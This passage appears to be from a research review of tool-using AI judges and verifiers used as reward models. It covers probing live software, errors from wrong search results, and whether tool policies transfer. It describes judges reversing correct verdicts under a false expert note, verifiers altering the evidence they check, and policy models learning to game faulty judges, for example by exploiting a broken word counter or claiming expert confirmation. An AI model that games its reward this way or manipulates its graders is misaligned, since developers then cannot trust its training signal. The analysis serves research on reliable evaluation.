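Wang and colleagues trained that small model as VeriCUA's judge, which decides what a second model, the probe, should inspect. To train it with GRPO, they would have needed it to verify the same final state several times, both with and without the probe, to see which worked better.

Wang and colleagues allow only one verification attempt per state because the original state is hard to restore. An agent can retry a task from a saved snapshot, but the verifier starts from wherever the agent ended up. That state may include an unsaved edit or an open dialog box, which replaying the agent's clicks won't reliably bring back. Two states can also differ in ways that their screenshots don't show. The verifier's probe changes the state too, for example by opening menus.

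This limit is more practical than absolute. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) saved a snapshot of an Android emulator after each attempt and ran every verification from it. Their verifier is also named VeriCUA, but it is a different one that is prompted, not trained. Cui and colleagues found that restoring snapshots on desktop machines was slow and took a lot of storage, and training would require many thousands of restores. A snapshot of one machine also wouldn't restore data on a remote website.

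Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the judge on about 1,270 trajectories from Kimi-K2.6, a larger model, keeping only those with correct verdicts. They then used REINFORCE++, a reinforcement learning method that compares each trajectory with the rest of the batch instead of with others from the same state:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here r_i is the reward for one verification, μ_B and σ_B² are the mean and variance over the batch, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The batch mixes unrelated tasks, so a correct verdict gets a positive advantage even on a trivial task, and a wrong verdict gets a negative advantage even on a hopeless one. This noise averages out only over many different states.

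It also means that no parallel attempt can show that a probe was unnecessary, so the reward has to penalize probing. The last column shows the advantages in a made-up batch with one of each of the first four outcomes.

| Outcome | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no probe | +1.0 | +1.18 |
| Correct, after probing | +0.7 | +0.75 |
| Wrong, after probing | −0.3 | −0.68 |
| Wrong, no probe | −0.7 | −1.25 |
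| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | |

These numbers imply a rule for when to look. Let q be the judge's chance of being right from the record alone, and p its chance after probing. If every attempt ends in a verdict, the expected rewards are:

$$E_{\text{no probe}} = 1.7q - 0.7, \qquad E_{\text{probe}} = p - 0.3$$

Probing raises the judge's expected reward when p, its accuracy with the probe, is greater than 1.7q − 0.4, where q is its accuracy without it. If q is 0.7, the probe has to raise accuracy to more than 79%. Once q passes about 0.82, even a probe that guarantees a correct verdict lowers the expected reward. If q is below 0.57, probing raises the expected reward even when the probe provides no information, because the penalty for a wrong verdict is smaller after a probe. A developer who wants a more careful verifier could narrow the gap between the rewards for a correct verdict without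 a probe (+1.0) and with one (+0.7).

### What the training achieved

Wang and colleagues trained judges of three sizes on 280 desktop tasks, then tested them on 414 desktop attempts, 100 phone attempts and 100 web attempts. The judges had no training on phone or web tasks. The figures show how often each judge agreed with the benchmark's scripts.

| Judge | Desktop | Phone | Web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
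| GPT-5.4, prompted with examples | 81.4 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 68.7 |
| 4B, prompted | 73.7 | 73.5 | 61.5 | 69.6 |
| 4B, trained | 82.0 | 77.5 | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| 2B, prompted | 66.5 | 65.0 | 55.0 | 62.2 |
| 2B, trained | 77.8 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 70.8 |
| 1B, prompted | 52.3 | 58.8 | 40.5 | 50.5 |
| 1B, trained | 77.1 | 75.5 | 62.3 | 71.6 |

The smallest judge, a 1B model, gained the most from training, 21 points on average, and ended up ahead of GPT-5.4. Part of that gain must come from learning basic competence, since the untrained model was wrong more often than right on web tasks. The 4B judge gained 1.25 points on web tasks, or about one more attempt judged correctly in every 100.

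Imitation improved the 4B judge more than reinforcement learning did on desktop tasks. Fine-tuning on Kimi's trajectories raised its accuracy from 73.7% to 79.4%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 82.0%. That second gain, about 11 of the 414 attempts, came mainly from verdicts that involved a probe, where learning from live software should help.

The trained judge also chose better checks. Wang and colleagues examined 33 desktop cases in which the record lacked the decisive evidence but the live software still had it. When the trained judge directed the probe, 61.9% of the probe's actions went toward relevant evidence, compared with 47.6% under GPT-5.4. Aimless scrolling and waiting fell from 16.2% under GPT-5.4 to 5.5% under the trained judge.

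Probing appeared to add eight points to the trained 4B judge's score on desktop tasks, but the true gain is probably smaller because the test counts an "uncertain" verdict as wrong. Without a probe, the judge has no way to resolve its uncertainty, but it would have been right some of the time if it had been forced to choose. The researchers also kept only attempts whose outcome stayed the same in six replays. This makes the comparison between verifiers fair, but it removes the unstable states that made training difficult.

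While a new agent trained on its verdicts, the judge tried to use its probe in only 4.3% of cases, down from 5.7% for the same model before the judge's own training. The share of its requests that did not properly reach the probe fell from 16.6% to 3.2%. The reward schedule encourages a low rate of probing in a judge that is usually right from the screenshots.

### When the check changes the result

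A verifier that operates software can change the result it is checking. Suppose an agent edits a document without saving it. The verifier closes the program to see whether the edit lasted, and clicks yes when a dialog box asks whether to save the changes. It then opens the file, finds the edit and reports success, even though the agent never saved it. A verifier can also undo a correct result. If the task was to leave an email unread, opening the message to check marks it as read.

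A change made by the probe can also spoil later checks, because in Wang and colleagues' system a second round of probing starts from whatever state the first one left. They record the correct outcome before probing starts, so the judge's training labels stay valid. To prevent other problems, they rely on instructions that forbid the probe to save, edit or delete.

VAGEN also relies mostly on instructions to protect the evidence. Cui and colleagues wanted to run the verifier several times on the same machine and take a majority vote, which works only if each run leaves the evidence unchanged. They told the model to make read-only checks and had a second model watch for actions that would change something. Accuracy was only slightly lower without these restrictions, which suggests Claude rarely damaged the evidence on these tasks. However, accuracy is an indirect measure, because a changed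 file doesn't always change the verdict. Cui and colleagues still recommend a sandbox with limited permissions, because a verifier that can run shell commands can also delete files.

Sun, Yu and colleagues enforce the restriction in code. Their verifier can use only a fixed list of read commands on the machine, and the system rejects inputs that could run other commands. The system also compares a digest, a kind of fingerprint, of the relevant stored data before and after each set of checks. Reading the clipboard affects the screen, so the system does that last.

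With these limits, the verifier's verdicts matched those of the benchmark's scripts on 90.5% of AndroidWorld phone tasks, against 78.4% for a judge that made a single pass over the record. The verifier accepted 7.7% of failed attempts, half the single-pass judge's rate. It reached no decision on 18% of the tasks, and these cases were counted as failure verdicts.

Read-only commands worked well there partly because the verifier had full administrative access to the phone's files and databases. Many desktop programs keep their current state on the screen or in memory, where a file read won't find it, and the mouse and keyboard were VAGEN's most valuable tools. These tools are also the hardest to make safe, because the same click can open a menu in one program and submit a form in another. It makes sense to read stored data before clicking anything, and preferably to click on a copy of the machine.

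## When a tool returns wrong or irrelevant results

A judge that leaves the evidence intact can still reach a wrong verdict, because the tool may return something false, outdated or irrelevant. Such a result can be worse than none if it overturns a verdict the judge would have gotten right without the tool. You et al. warn that a verdict can look well supported even though an earlier step went wrong.

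### How an error gets into a verdict

The mistake can start with the query. Suppose answer A correctly gives 2004 as the year the country of Georgia adopted its current flag, and answer B gives 2003. The judge searches for "Georgia flag adopted", finds several accurate pages about the US state, which adopted its flag in 2003, and picks B.

A page can also be about the right subject but too old. OpenRM searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so on a question about Britain's current prime minister it would find Theresa May and might reject an answer that names the current one. A test built from documents of the same age wouldn't reveal this problem. One trivia question in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* is which North African country has a plain green flag. The answer key lists Libya, which replaced that flag in 2011, and the top search result describes the old flag in the past tense. The judge correctly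 rejected the answer it was given, "Chad", but it would probably have accepted "Libya", and the benchmark would have counted that judgment as correct.

A script that a judge uses to check a response can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a poem may have at most 100 words, and the script counts them by splitting the text at every space. It counts the last word of one line and the first word of the next as one word, because only a line break separates them. The script therefore counts 95 words in a 110-word poem of 16 lines, and the poem passes.

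Finally, the judge can misread a correct tool result. Shi and colleagues describe a judge that had to check a bug fix in VoteNet, a program that detects objects in 3D scans. It opened the right file and read all several hundred lines, but didn't recognize the bug, which was a layer set up for 256 inputs instead of 512. In a case from Lù and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7, acting as the judge, accepted a recording because it overlooked that the user had sent the requested message to the wrong channel.

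The recorded verdict can be wrong even when a judge reads a tool's result correctly. Another judge in Shi and colleagues' tests searched for a file that an agent should have created, found that it didn't exist, and wrote that the agent had failed, but the recorded verdict was a pass. The judge may have run out of tokens before giving its final verdict, or the software may have taken the verdict from an earlier piece of text.

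A second judge may also miss such errors. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests how well judges find faults in the work of research agents, and the best overall score for faults in tool use was 54.5%. Several of the strongest models were fairly good at catching badly formed calls but had more trouble spotting statements the evidence didn't support.

### Live search made RewardAgent slightly worse

RewardAgent's factuality checker can take its evidence from Google or from the language model's memory, so Peng and colleagues could compare the two sources with the rest of the system unchanged. The table shows accuracy for the versions built on GPT-4o mini and Llama3-8B.

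| Test | GPT-4o mini, memory | GPT-4o mini, search | Llama, memory | Llama, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, normal | 86.0 | 84.2 | 79.3 | 76.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 60.2 | 59.7 | 53.5 | 49.9 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 68.2 | 60.7 | 52.9 | 55.2 |
| IFBench, three or more broken constraints | 78.7 | 68.1 | 70.2 | 74.5 |
| IFBench, two broken constraints | 69.2 | 80.5 | 63.9 | 69.2 |
| IFBench, one broken constraint | 78.0 | 76.1 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
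| Overall | 72.5 | 70.3 | 63.2 | 62.5 |

The largest loss that matters was on JudgeBench, where the GPT-4o mini version's score fell by 7.5 points. Peng and colleagues suggest that the search results may have contained noise or irrelevant material, but leave the analysis to future work.

The IFBench rows are a reason for caution. The pairs there differ in whether they follow instructions, which RewardAgent checks with Python in both versions, so search shouldn't matter much. Yet the GPT-4o mini version lost 10.6 points on one group and gained 11.3 on another. The factuality checker may have run on some of these pairs and shifted the totals, or the results may vary from run to run. Chance could also explain some of both changes on the knowledge part of JudgeBench, which has only 154 pairs. The 7.5-point drop there amounts to 11 or 12 pairs, and the Llama version's gain to three or four.

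Search worked much better in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, raising the accuracy of every judge on every set of questions. The questions probably explain much of the difference. Trivia questions have short answers that often appear word for word in a search result, such as the name of the actor who voiced a cartoon character. JudgeBench takes its knowledge questions from difficult exams, and the judge may still have to work out the answer after finding a page on the right topic. The judge's own knowledge matters too. The largest gain in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* was on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, where Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 44% to 88%. The Llama version of RewardAgent was already close to guessing on JudgeBench, so a bad page could not lower its accuracy much.

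### Picking out the page that matters

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) measured how much irrelevant material worsens a fact checker's performance. The claims came from language models' answers to questions about rumors on Japanese social media. Three annotators labeled each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to settle, and recorded the passage they relied on. Six models then classified 1,738 of the claims using different amounts of evidence.

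In the table, "one page" is an excerpt of up to 6,000 characters around the deciding passage. "Ten pages" is up to ten excerpts of 600 characters, one of which contains that passage. The total length is similar, but in the last column the model must work out which page to rely on. The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the three labels equal weight.

| Model | No evidence | Deciding passage | One page | Ten pages |
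|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.444 | 0.691 | 0.569 | 0.458 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.463 | 0.695 | 0.670 | 0.622 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.485 | 0.752 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.490 | 0.724 | 0.629 | 0.581 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.549 | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.600 | 0.753 | 0.718 | 0.705 |

Given only the deciding passage, the four small open models did nearly as well as the commercial ones. Given ten pages, Llama-3.1-Swallow did barely better than with no evidence, while GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 did about as well as with one page. Most trained judges in this field are as small as these open models, which have 8 to 12 billion parameters.

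The open models did even worse when Niwa and colleagues showed them the question and the full answer along with the claim. Given the deciding passage, LLM-jp-4 called 54% of claims supported when it saw each claim alone and 93% when it also saw the answer. The prompt told it to use the answer only to work out what words such as "it" referred to, but the model apparently treated the answer as evidence for the claims in it. This is a serious problem for a reward model, which normally reads the whole answer. Findeis and colleagues' fact checker avoids the problem by rewriting each claim to make sense on its own before checking it.

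Telling a model the date doesn't reliably fix outdated knowledge. The right answer to 46% of the questions could change over time, so Niwa and colleagues also told the models when the annotators had collected the evidence. This made a significant difference for only three of the six models, and it raised some scores and lowered others.

### Following false evidence and overruling good evidence

Li and colleagues tested whether Themis bases its scores on what its tools return. They selected answer pairs that Themis had ranked correctly and altered the tool's output. For a question about the weather in New York on a certain day, for example, they changed the output from "Sunny", which matched the correct answer, to "Raining", which made that answer wrong. Themis's accuracy, measured against the altered output, fell only marginally, though they give no figure.

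Themis therefore relied on the evidence, and it would have relied on false evidence in the same way. The test doesn't show what happens when a tool contradicts information the judge learned in training, because the judge could not have learned the weather on a particular day. Themis might, for example, have disregarded a calculator result of 5 for 2 + 2.

Judges can also fail when the evidence is correct. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges correct evidence and a false opinion about the verdict. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an agent had completed its task. The researchers ran each judge three times on every case and took the majority result as its normal verdict. They then added a sentence claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion, and ran the case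 three more times.

The false note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but then deferred to the supposed expert and marked the agent's work as a failure.

In between two-thirds and three-quarters of these reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion in its own words, then abandoned it. Smaller judges also invented support for the note or stopped investigating as soon as something seemed to agree with it. Better tools would do little to stop judges from abandoning a right conclusion, because those judges already had the evidence they needed.

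A note stating that a fault was present influenced the judge much more than one asking it to check for a fault, and "definitely" had more influence than "might". The effect was about half as strong when the note appeared partway through the agent's record instead of in the instructions. A false statement on a web page might therefore have less influence than one in the prompt, although Brown and colleagues didn't test tool results.

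In runs with more steps, the two Claude judges changed their verdicts somewhat more often, while the two open-weight judges changed theirs less often than in shorter runs. This doesn't show that investigating makes a judge easier to sway, because the relationship is weak and difficult cases probably take more steps and leave more room for doubt.

### Failed calls say little about wrong verdicts

The figures that Zhang, Fu and colleagues collected for AgentV-RL, their judge of math solutions, suggest that a judge's tool logs don't show which verdicts to distrust.

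| | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Python calls | 1.60 | 1.34 |
| Median Python calls | 1 | 0 |
| Calls that ran and returned a result | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Calls with a Python error | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Calls over the limit of three | 2.1% | 2.0% |

A script that solves the wrong equation still counts as having run, so the table doesn't show how many calls gave misleading results. Crashes were almost equally common whether the verdict was right or wrong, so reducing them further would probably fix few mistakes.

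The median shows that at least half of the wrong verdicts came from trajectories with no Python call, so a bad tool result can't explain them. In some, the model may have skipped a call that would have helped. Others may involve logic errors that Python couldn't have revealed.

### When a call is worth the risk

A judge should call a tool only if the gain from good evidence outweighs the damage from bad evidence. Let p₀ be its accuracy alone, p_good its accuracy with good evidence, p_bad its accuracy with bad evidence, and g the share of calls that return good evidence. Calling raises accuracy when

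$$g\,p_{\text{good}} + (1-g)\,p_{\text{bad}} > p_0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad g > \frac{p_0 - p_{\text{bad}}}{p_{\text{good}} - p_{\text{bad}}}$$

Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time without a tool, 95% with good evidence from the tool and 40% with bad evidence (these numbers are invented). Calling the tool then improves accuracy on average only if the evidence is good more than about 55% of the time (0.30 / 0.55). The other rows below change one number at a time.

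| Judge | Alone | With good evidence | With bad evidence | Share of good evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 70% | 95% | 40% | 55% |
| Knows more | 85% | 95% | 40% | 82% |
| Knows less | 50% | 95% | 40% | 18% |
| Is harder to mislead | 70% | 95% | 60% | 29% |
| Often misreads good evidence | 70% | 80% | 40% | 75% |

The same search engine can therefore help a weak judge and hurt a strong one. RewardAgent's results on JudgeBench fit this pattern but are too few to confirm it. Making a judge harder to mislead can help as much as improving the search. If the judge recognized half of all bad results and fell back on its own verdict in those cases, its accuracy with bad evidence would rise from 40% to 55%, and the break-even point would fall from 55% to 38%.

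These averages don't show differences between questions. A judge may know least about obscure subjects, and the pages on those subjects may also be the worst. Developers should estimate the four numbers separately for each kind of question, and require a larger expected benefit before calling the tool if calls are slow or expensive.

### How a policy model learns to exploit the errors

When a judge's verdicts train a policy model, random mistakes mostly slow training because they don't consistently favor any kind of answer, but systematic mistakes reward whatever feature of an answer triggers them.

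Suppose a policy model writes eight 110-word poems for the prompt with the 100-word limit, and the reward is 1 if the faulty word-counting script finds no more than 100 words and 0 otherwise. Seven of the poems have a few long lines and fail. The eighth has 16 short lines, so the script counts 95 words and the poem passes. Under GRPO, the eighth poem gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. The update makes short lines more likely but doesn't favor using fewer words, even if the policy model has no information about the script.

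Search can create similar incentives. A judge that searches a 2018 encyclopedia would reward answers that were true in 2018, even if they are now false. A judge that rejects only claims contradicted by a search result would favor claims too obscure to look up. And if a judge defers to confident statements, a policy model could learn to write that experts have confirmed its answer. Brown and colleagues' false note had less effect partway through an agent's record than in the instructions, so such a sentence might also have less effect inside an answer. But LLM-jp-4's 93% suggests that it could still easily sway some judges' verdicts.

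You et al. warn that training on verdicts can reinforce systematic errors, and that search results and files can contain instructions aimed at the judge. The warning is general, and they don't test it with an experiment. Brown et al. cite earlier work in which agentic verifiers became less robust as a policy model trained against them.

### Which defenses have evidence behind them

Consulting several sources helps only if they make different mistakes. If three independent pages are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time, but three copies of one page are still right only 70% of the time. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* tested a judge with three, six and nine search results. The number of results made almost no difference on three of the four question sets. On PopQA, the judge was confident enough to give a verdict 48% of the time with three results, 41% with six and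 36% with nine. For small judges, a few relevant results seem better than a long list.

**Searching only when unsure, and abstaining.** *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* combines both in one procedure. The judge first decides without searching, and the system reads off the probability p that it gave to "True". It converts this into an uncertainty score, the entropy:

$$U = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

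A judge that gives "True" a probability of 0.95 has an uncertainty of 0.20, and one that gives it 0.6 has an uncertainty of 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. If the uncertainty is below a first threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise it searches and asks the judge again. It accepts the new verdict if the new uncertainty is below a second threshold, and abstains otherwise. The researchers set both thresholds on labeled questions so that the error rate among accepted verdicts should stay below a chosen limit.

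With its error rate limited to 20%, Qwen3-8B had an error rate of 18% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. It gave a verdict on 74% of the questions, compared with 5% when it couldn't search. Most of this increase came from asking again with a different prompt, since the judge still gave a verdict on 57% of the questions when the same procedure was run with the search results left blank.

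The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers tried many pairs of thresholds on the same data and kept the best. A strict correction for this lowers the share of accepted verdicts from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, and from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The researchers consider the correction far too cautious, and the measured error rates stayed within the limits without it.

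Those limits also held when the searches were repeated three months later, although more than half of the distinct pages in the two sets of top results appeared in only one set. This is good evidence that ordinary turnover on the web does little harm. The evidence is weaker for facts that have changed, since most trivia answers stay the same, and for pages written to mislead the judge.

Searching only when unsure saves time and keeps bad pages from overturning a judge's confident, correct verdicts. Qwen3-14B settled 45% of one set of trivia questions without searching. But a judge that searches only when unsure might never check its confident mistakes. Without search, Qwen3-14B wrote that Steve Carell voiced a surfer in *SpongeBob SquarePants* and called it "a well-documented fact". The first search result showed that the actor was Johnny Depp.

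Abstaining works well if a person can review the undecided cases. In training, a developer can leave out pairs without a verdict, but these tend to be hard, so the policy model would learn mostly from easy comparisons.

**Warning the judge.** Brown and colleagues tried several simple ways to make judges less suggestible. With these methods, the false note overturned fewer correct verdicts, but none eliminated the problem. They also made judges less likely to accept a correct note when their own verdict was wrong. A general instruction to distrust outside information would probably have the same drawback with search results.

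The most direct approach is to train the judge on corrupted tool results, though this has the least evidence behind it. A developer could replace some results with false or irrelevant ones, keep the original preference labels, and reward the judge for still reaching the right verdict. Themis's training blanks out a few tool results, but this only prepares a judge for a tool that returns nothing. A false result is harder to handle because it looks like a real one.

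The share of corrupted results in training would affect how much the judge trusts a tool. Suppose a judge is 70% sure that answer A is better, and a tool indicates B. If the tool is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of the judge's, the probability that B is better is 89%, so the judge should switch to B. If the tool is right only 60% of the time, the probability is 39%, and the judge should stay with A. A judge will learn to follow a tool every time if the tool is always right in training, and to ignore it if too many of its results are false. To choose a realistic share, a developer could check a few hundred real tool results by hand, separately for each tool, since a calculator is more reliable than a search engine.

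## Testing whether the learned tool policy transfers

Training on corrupted results may prepare a judge for tools that fail, but a judge in use will also have to handle tasks and tools that weren't in its training. Papers often describe a judge as generalizing when it scores well on an outside benchmark, but that can mean three different things.

A judge trained to check math and code with Python could transfer what it learned to comparing travel plans in three ways. It may pick the better plan. It may run Python when the traveler has a budget and the costs need adding up, but not when the plans differ only in tone. It may also work out how to search a train timetable, a tool it wasn't trained on, from a short description. High accuracy doesn't imply the other two abilities, since a judge could choose well by reading the plans carefully without calling a tool.

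Most of the published evidence is about accuracy, and very little is about when judges call tools. Only one judge seems to have been tested on a kind of tool it wasn't trained with.

### Accuracy on new tasks

Li and colleagues tested Themis on a small sample from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless chat. They compared it with two scalar models trained on the same TARA pairs without tools, then fine-tuned all three on 500 chat examples and tested them again.

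| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large, scalar | 51.66 | 52.50 |
| Vicuna-7B, scalar | 35.78 | 65.83 |
| Themis | 55.00 | 70.00 |

The paper gives the sample size as 150 pairs, but the percentages fit 120. On that count, Themis got 66 pairs right before fine-tuning. Guessing would get about 60, give or take five or six, so Themis was close to chance. It led the scalar Vicuna model by 19 points mostly because Vicuna did worse than chance. Something Vicuna learned from TARA, perhaps a preference for a certain length or phrasing, made it favor the wrong response on chat. After fine-tuning, the lead shrank to about five pairs. It was similar (77.59% to 72.34%) when Li and colleagues included 50,000 HH-RLHF examples in the training data from the start.

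Themis did better on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Its highest-scored choice was correct 36.8% of the time, against 30.7% for the scalar Vicuna model. That is about 50 more questions, too many to attribute to chance. The benchmark was new to Themis, but it had trained on similar checks, since more than two-thirds of TARA consists of factual questions with a search tool.

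OpenRM did much better on unfamiliar data. Hu and colleagues trained it on long factual answers, and it scored 79.42% on PandaLM, a test of general instruction following, and 77.66% on RewardBench. On the same two tests, RRM-7B, a text-only judge trained on about 15 times as many examples, scored 77.74% and 78.54%, and RM-R1 scored 72.71% and 68.34%.

The RewardBench comparison is shaky, however. Xu and colleagues measured the same 7B version of RM-R1 at 85.2%, 17 points higher than Hu and colleagues did, and RRM-7B at 82.2%. With those figures, OpenRM would score below both. The two groups may have used different prompts or different parts of the benchmark. Hu and colleagues also don't report scores on either test for Qwen-2.5-7B, the model they started from, so it's hard to tell how much the training helped.

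There is some evidence that RewardBench was new to OpenRM. In a plot of training examples and RewardBench items by similarity, OpenRM's training data barely overlapped with the benchmark, while that of RM-R1, RRM and another judge overlapped a lot. Overlap in such a plot shows similar subject matter rather than copied questions, but it suggests that the other three judges had an easier test. OpenRM also agreed with the labels in UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, on 75.18% of pairs, compared with 68.87% for RM-R1.

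Many of TIR-Judge's good scores come from new questions on familiar tasks. Xu and colleagues removed training prompts that shared a run of eight words with a benchmark, which guards against memorized questions, but the training data and PPE both include problems from MATH. IFBench tests transfer better because it has many constraints that no program can check, such as a request for a certain style, whereas most of the instruction data in training is checkable. TIR-Judge-Zero 8B scored 68.9% on IFBench, 7.6 points above the untrained model without tools. Xu and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of constraint, so the gain may come mostly from those that Python can check.

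They also used TIR-Judge to choose among programs that DeepSeek-Coder wrote for BigCodeBench, a set of 1,139 coding problems that use many software libraries. DeepSeek-Coder solved 285 with a single attempt, 379 when RRM-7B, a text-only judge, picked from its attempts, and 448 when TIR-Judge did. TIR-Judge's training included code, so this is a harder version of a known task, but the gain over the text-only judge is large.

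AgentV-RL was tested further from its training data. Zhang, Fu and colleagues trained it only on math solutions, then had it judge programs for LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. It was right 70.86% of the time, against 57.14% for its base model, Qwen3-4B. The percentages fit a sample of 175 programs, which would make the difference 24 programs. The learned procedure of planning, checking and reviewing evidently works on code too. It is unclear whether Python helped, because they did not repeat the test with Python switched off. On the math problems in MATH500, the judge kept most of its advantage without Python.

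### Whether the calls still come at the right time

A good tool policy should produce more calls where they help than where they don't, on new tasks as well as old ones. Testing this requires counting calls, but none of the four groups reports how often its judge called a tool in these tests.

| Judge | Transfer test | Tools available | New kind of tool? | Same judge also run without tools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
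| Themis | HH-RLHF, TruthfulQA | same as in training | no | no |
| OpenRM | PandaLM, RewardBench | Wikipedia and arXiv search | no | no |
| TIR-Judge | IFBench, BigCodeBench | Python | no | no, but a separate text-only judge exists |
| AgentV-RL | LiveCodeBench | Python | no | no |
| AgentV-RL | HotpotQA | web search | yes | no |

Li and colleagues counted Themis's tool calls on TARA. During training, the total rose and then fell, while incorrect calls gradually declined. But every TARA item has a suitable tool, so these counts can't show whether Themis refrains from calling a tool when it doesn't need one.

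In the published examples from TruthfulQA, Themis uses its search tools sensibly. Asked what CERN did in 2012, it searched Google to confirm that the laboratory had discovered the Higgs boson. For a question about the trails that aircraft leave in the sky, it searched Google, found that they are condensed water vapor, and then confirmed this on Wikipedia.

In a more revealing example, Themis had to score an answer about the fight-or-flight response. It wrote that the answer was well-established psychology and that it didn't need a tool, then called Google with an empty query and got back dictionary definitions of the word "none". Li and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness, because Themis disregarded the useless result and gave the answer a suitably low score. But the call was also needless, as Themis had correctly written before making it. One would expect needless calls from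 a model whose training examples all contain a call.

OpenRM's behavior is hard to interpret because its prompt encourages the judge to search, and to try a different query if the first finds nothing useful. The judge may therefore search often on any benchmark, whatever it learned in training. RewardBench would be a good test, since the better response in many of its pairs depends on a bug in a program or on whether to refuse a dangerous request, and neither Wikipedia nor arXiv is likely to help with those. A judge with a good tool policy should rarely search there. In the one worked example from outside data, the question about Romanian culture, OpenRM ran a search it didn't need.

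The best clue about when to call tools comes from an experiment on TIR-Judge's training data. Xu and colleagues trained the judge with the same reinforcement learning on chat data alone, on reasoning data alone, and on the full mixture. Training on either type alone transferred poorly to other tasks, and the mixture did better. They think the single-type sets contained too few prompts that need a tool, so the judge never fully learned to use Python.

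This explanation fits the judge trained on chat, where calling Python loses most of the reward. It fits less well for the judge trained on reasoning, because Python is most useful for math and code. That judge lacked practice at answering without Python. Its weakness on chat could come from needless Python calls or from never having learned what people like in a conversation. Counting its Python calls on chat pairs would help distinguish these causes. The amount of data could also matter, since chat and safety make up only 5,000 of the 26,361 items in the full mixture.

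Chat requests with a strict word limit would show whether the judge trained on the full mixture calls tools based on need or only on the type of prompt.

Results from models that solve problems give some reason to expect transfer. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a model that learned to use a code interpreter on math problems alone and then used it effectively on other kinds of reasoning. *AdaReasoner* (2026) reports how often a model that answers questions about images calls its tools on each task. The model used a tool for marking points about 3.2 times per item when planning a route, but only about once when verifying one. Similar counts would be easy to collect for a reward model and would show whether it adapts its tool use to the task, but not whether each call was worth making.

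### Tools that training didn't include

Developers do not appear to have tested any judge published by late 2026 with tools they deliberately withheld from training. AgentV-RL comes closest. Zhang, Fu and colleagues trained it with Python as its only tool, then gave it web search to judge answers to 150 HotpotQA questions. It scored 66.00%, against 40.00% for Qwen3-4B.

This result suggests that the judge adapted to a new tool, but it has several other possible explanations. The published prompts describe a math solution and offer only Python, so the HotpotQA test must have used different instructions. Zhang, Fu and colleagues write that web retrieval grounds the verdict, but they don't make clear whether the judge wrote its own queries or the system fetched pages automatically. If retrieval was automatic, the judge had no tool decisions to make.

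Retrieved text can also produce a gain this large without any training. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, retrieved text raised the accuracy of untrained judges by 3 to 44 points. A fair comparison would give Qwen3-4B the same search results and also run AgentV-RL without them.

Qwen3-4B's 40% score is below the 50% expected from guessing, and it may have accepted nearly every answer. If it accepted all of them, 40% of the answers were correct, and a judge that rejected everything would have scored 60%, only six points below AgentV-RL. A stricter judge would then score much higher than Qwen3-4B even if it ignored the search results. The paper doesn't give the share of correct answers, so we can't check this. Mistral-Small-24B scored 63.00%, close enough to AgentV-RL that chance could explain the gap.

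Studies of other models have tested unfamiliar tools more directly. *LogT* (2026) describes a model that learned to zoom in on details of photos. Its developers rotated the photos in V*, the test of small details, and gave the model a rotation tool it had never seen. The trained model beat its base model by 21.99 points. But only the trained model seems to have had the rotation tool, and it was probably already better at finding details, so the tool's share of the gain is unknown.

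*SCRIBE* (2025), about a model that answers students' questions, has the most useful numbers because it reports how often the model called tools. The developers added a web search tool after training and tested the model on 27 questions that GPT-4o had generated to require it. The model searched nine times, so it didn't search on at least 18 of them. On 192 older questions, most of which didn't need the web, it searched 25 times, compared with seven for the model before training. Its answers also got slightly worse when the tool was available. Many of the extra searches were probably needless, though the developers count them as a sign that tool use generalizes. The model could call an unfamiliar tool but was poor at deciding when to use it.

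"Unseen" can also mean different things. *AdaReasoner* tests new tools by rewriting the definitions of all its tools but keeping the functions behind them. This shows whether a model depends on familiar wording, but not whether it can learn to do something new. Its test of new tasks withholds two tasks from the first stage of training but includes them in the second, so the finished model has practiced on them. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) sorts test tools more finely, by how closely their documentation resembles that of the training tools. By that standard, a second search engine would be only slightly new to OpenRM, while a calculator would be very new.

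### A test that separates the three claims

You et al. call for dedicated tests of how reliably judges seek evidence. A suitable test could extend the travel example. A judge trained with Python on math, code and checkable instructions would also get a tool for searching the timetable of an invented railway. Because the railway is invented, neither the judge nor its base model could have learned the timetable in earlier training, and Python can't supply it. The test would have four parts, each with equal numbers of pairs that do and don't need the tool.

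| | Python (seen in training) | Timetable search (unseen) |
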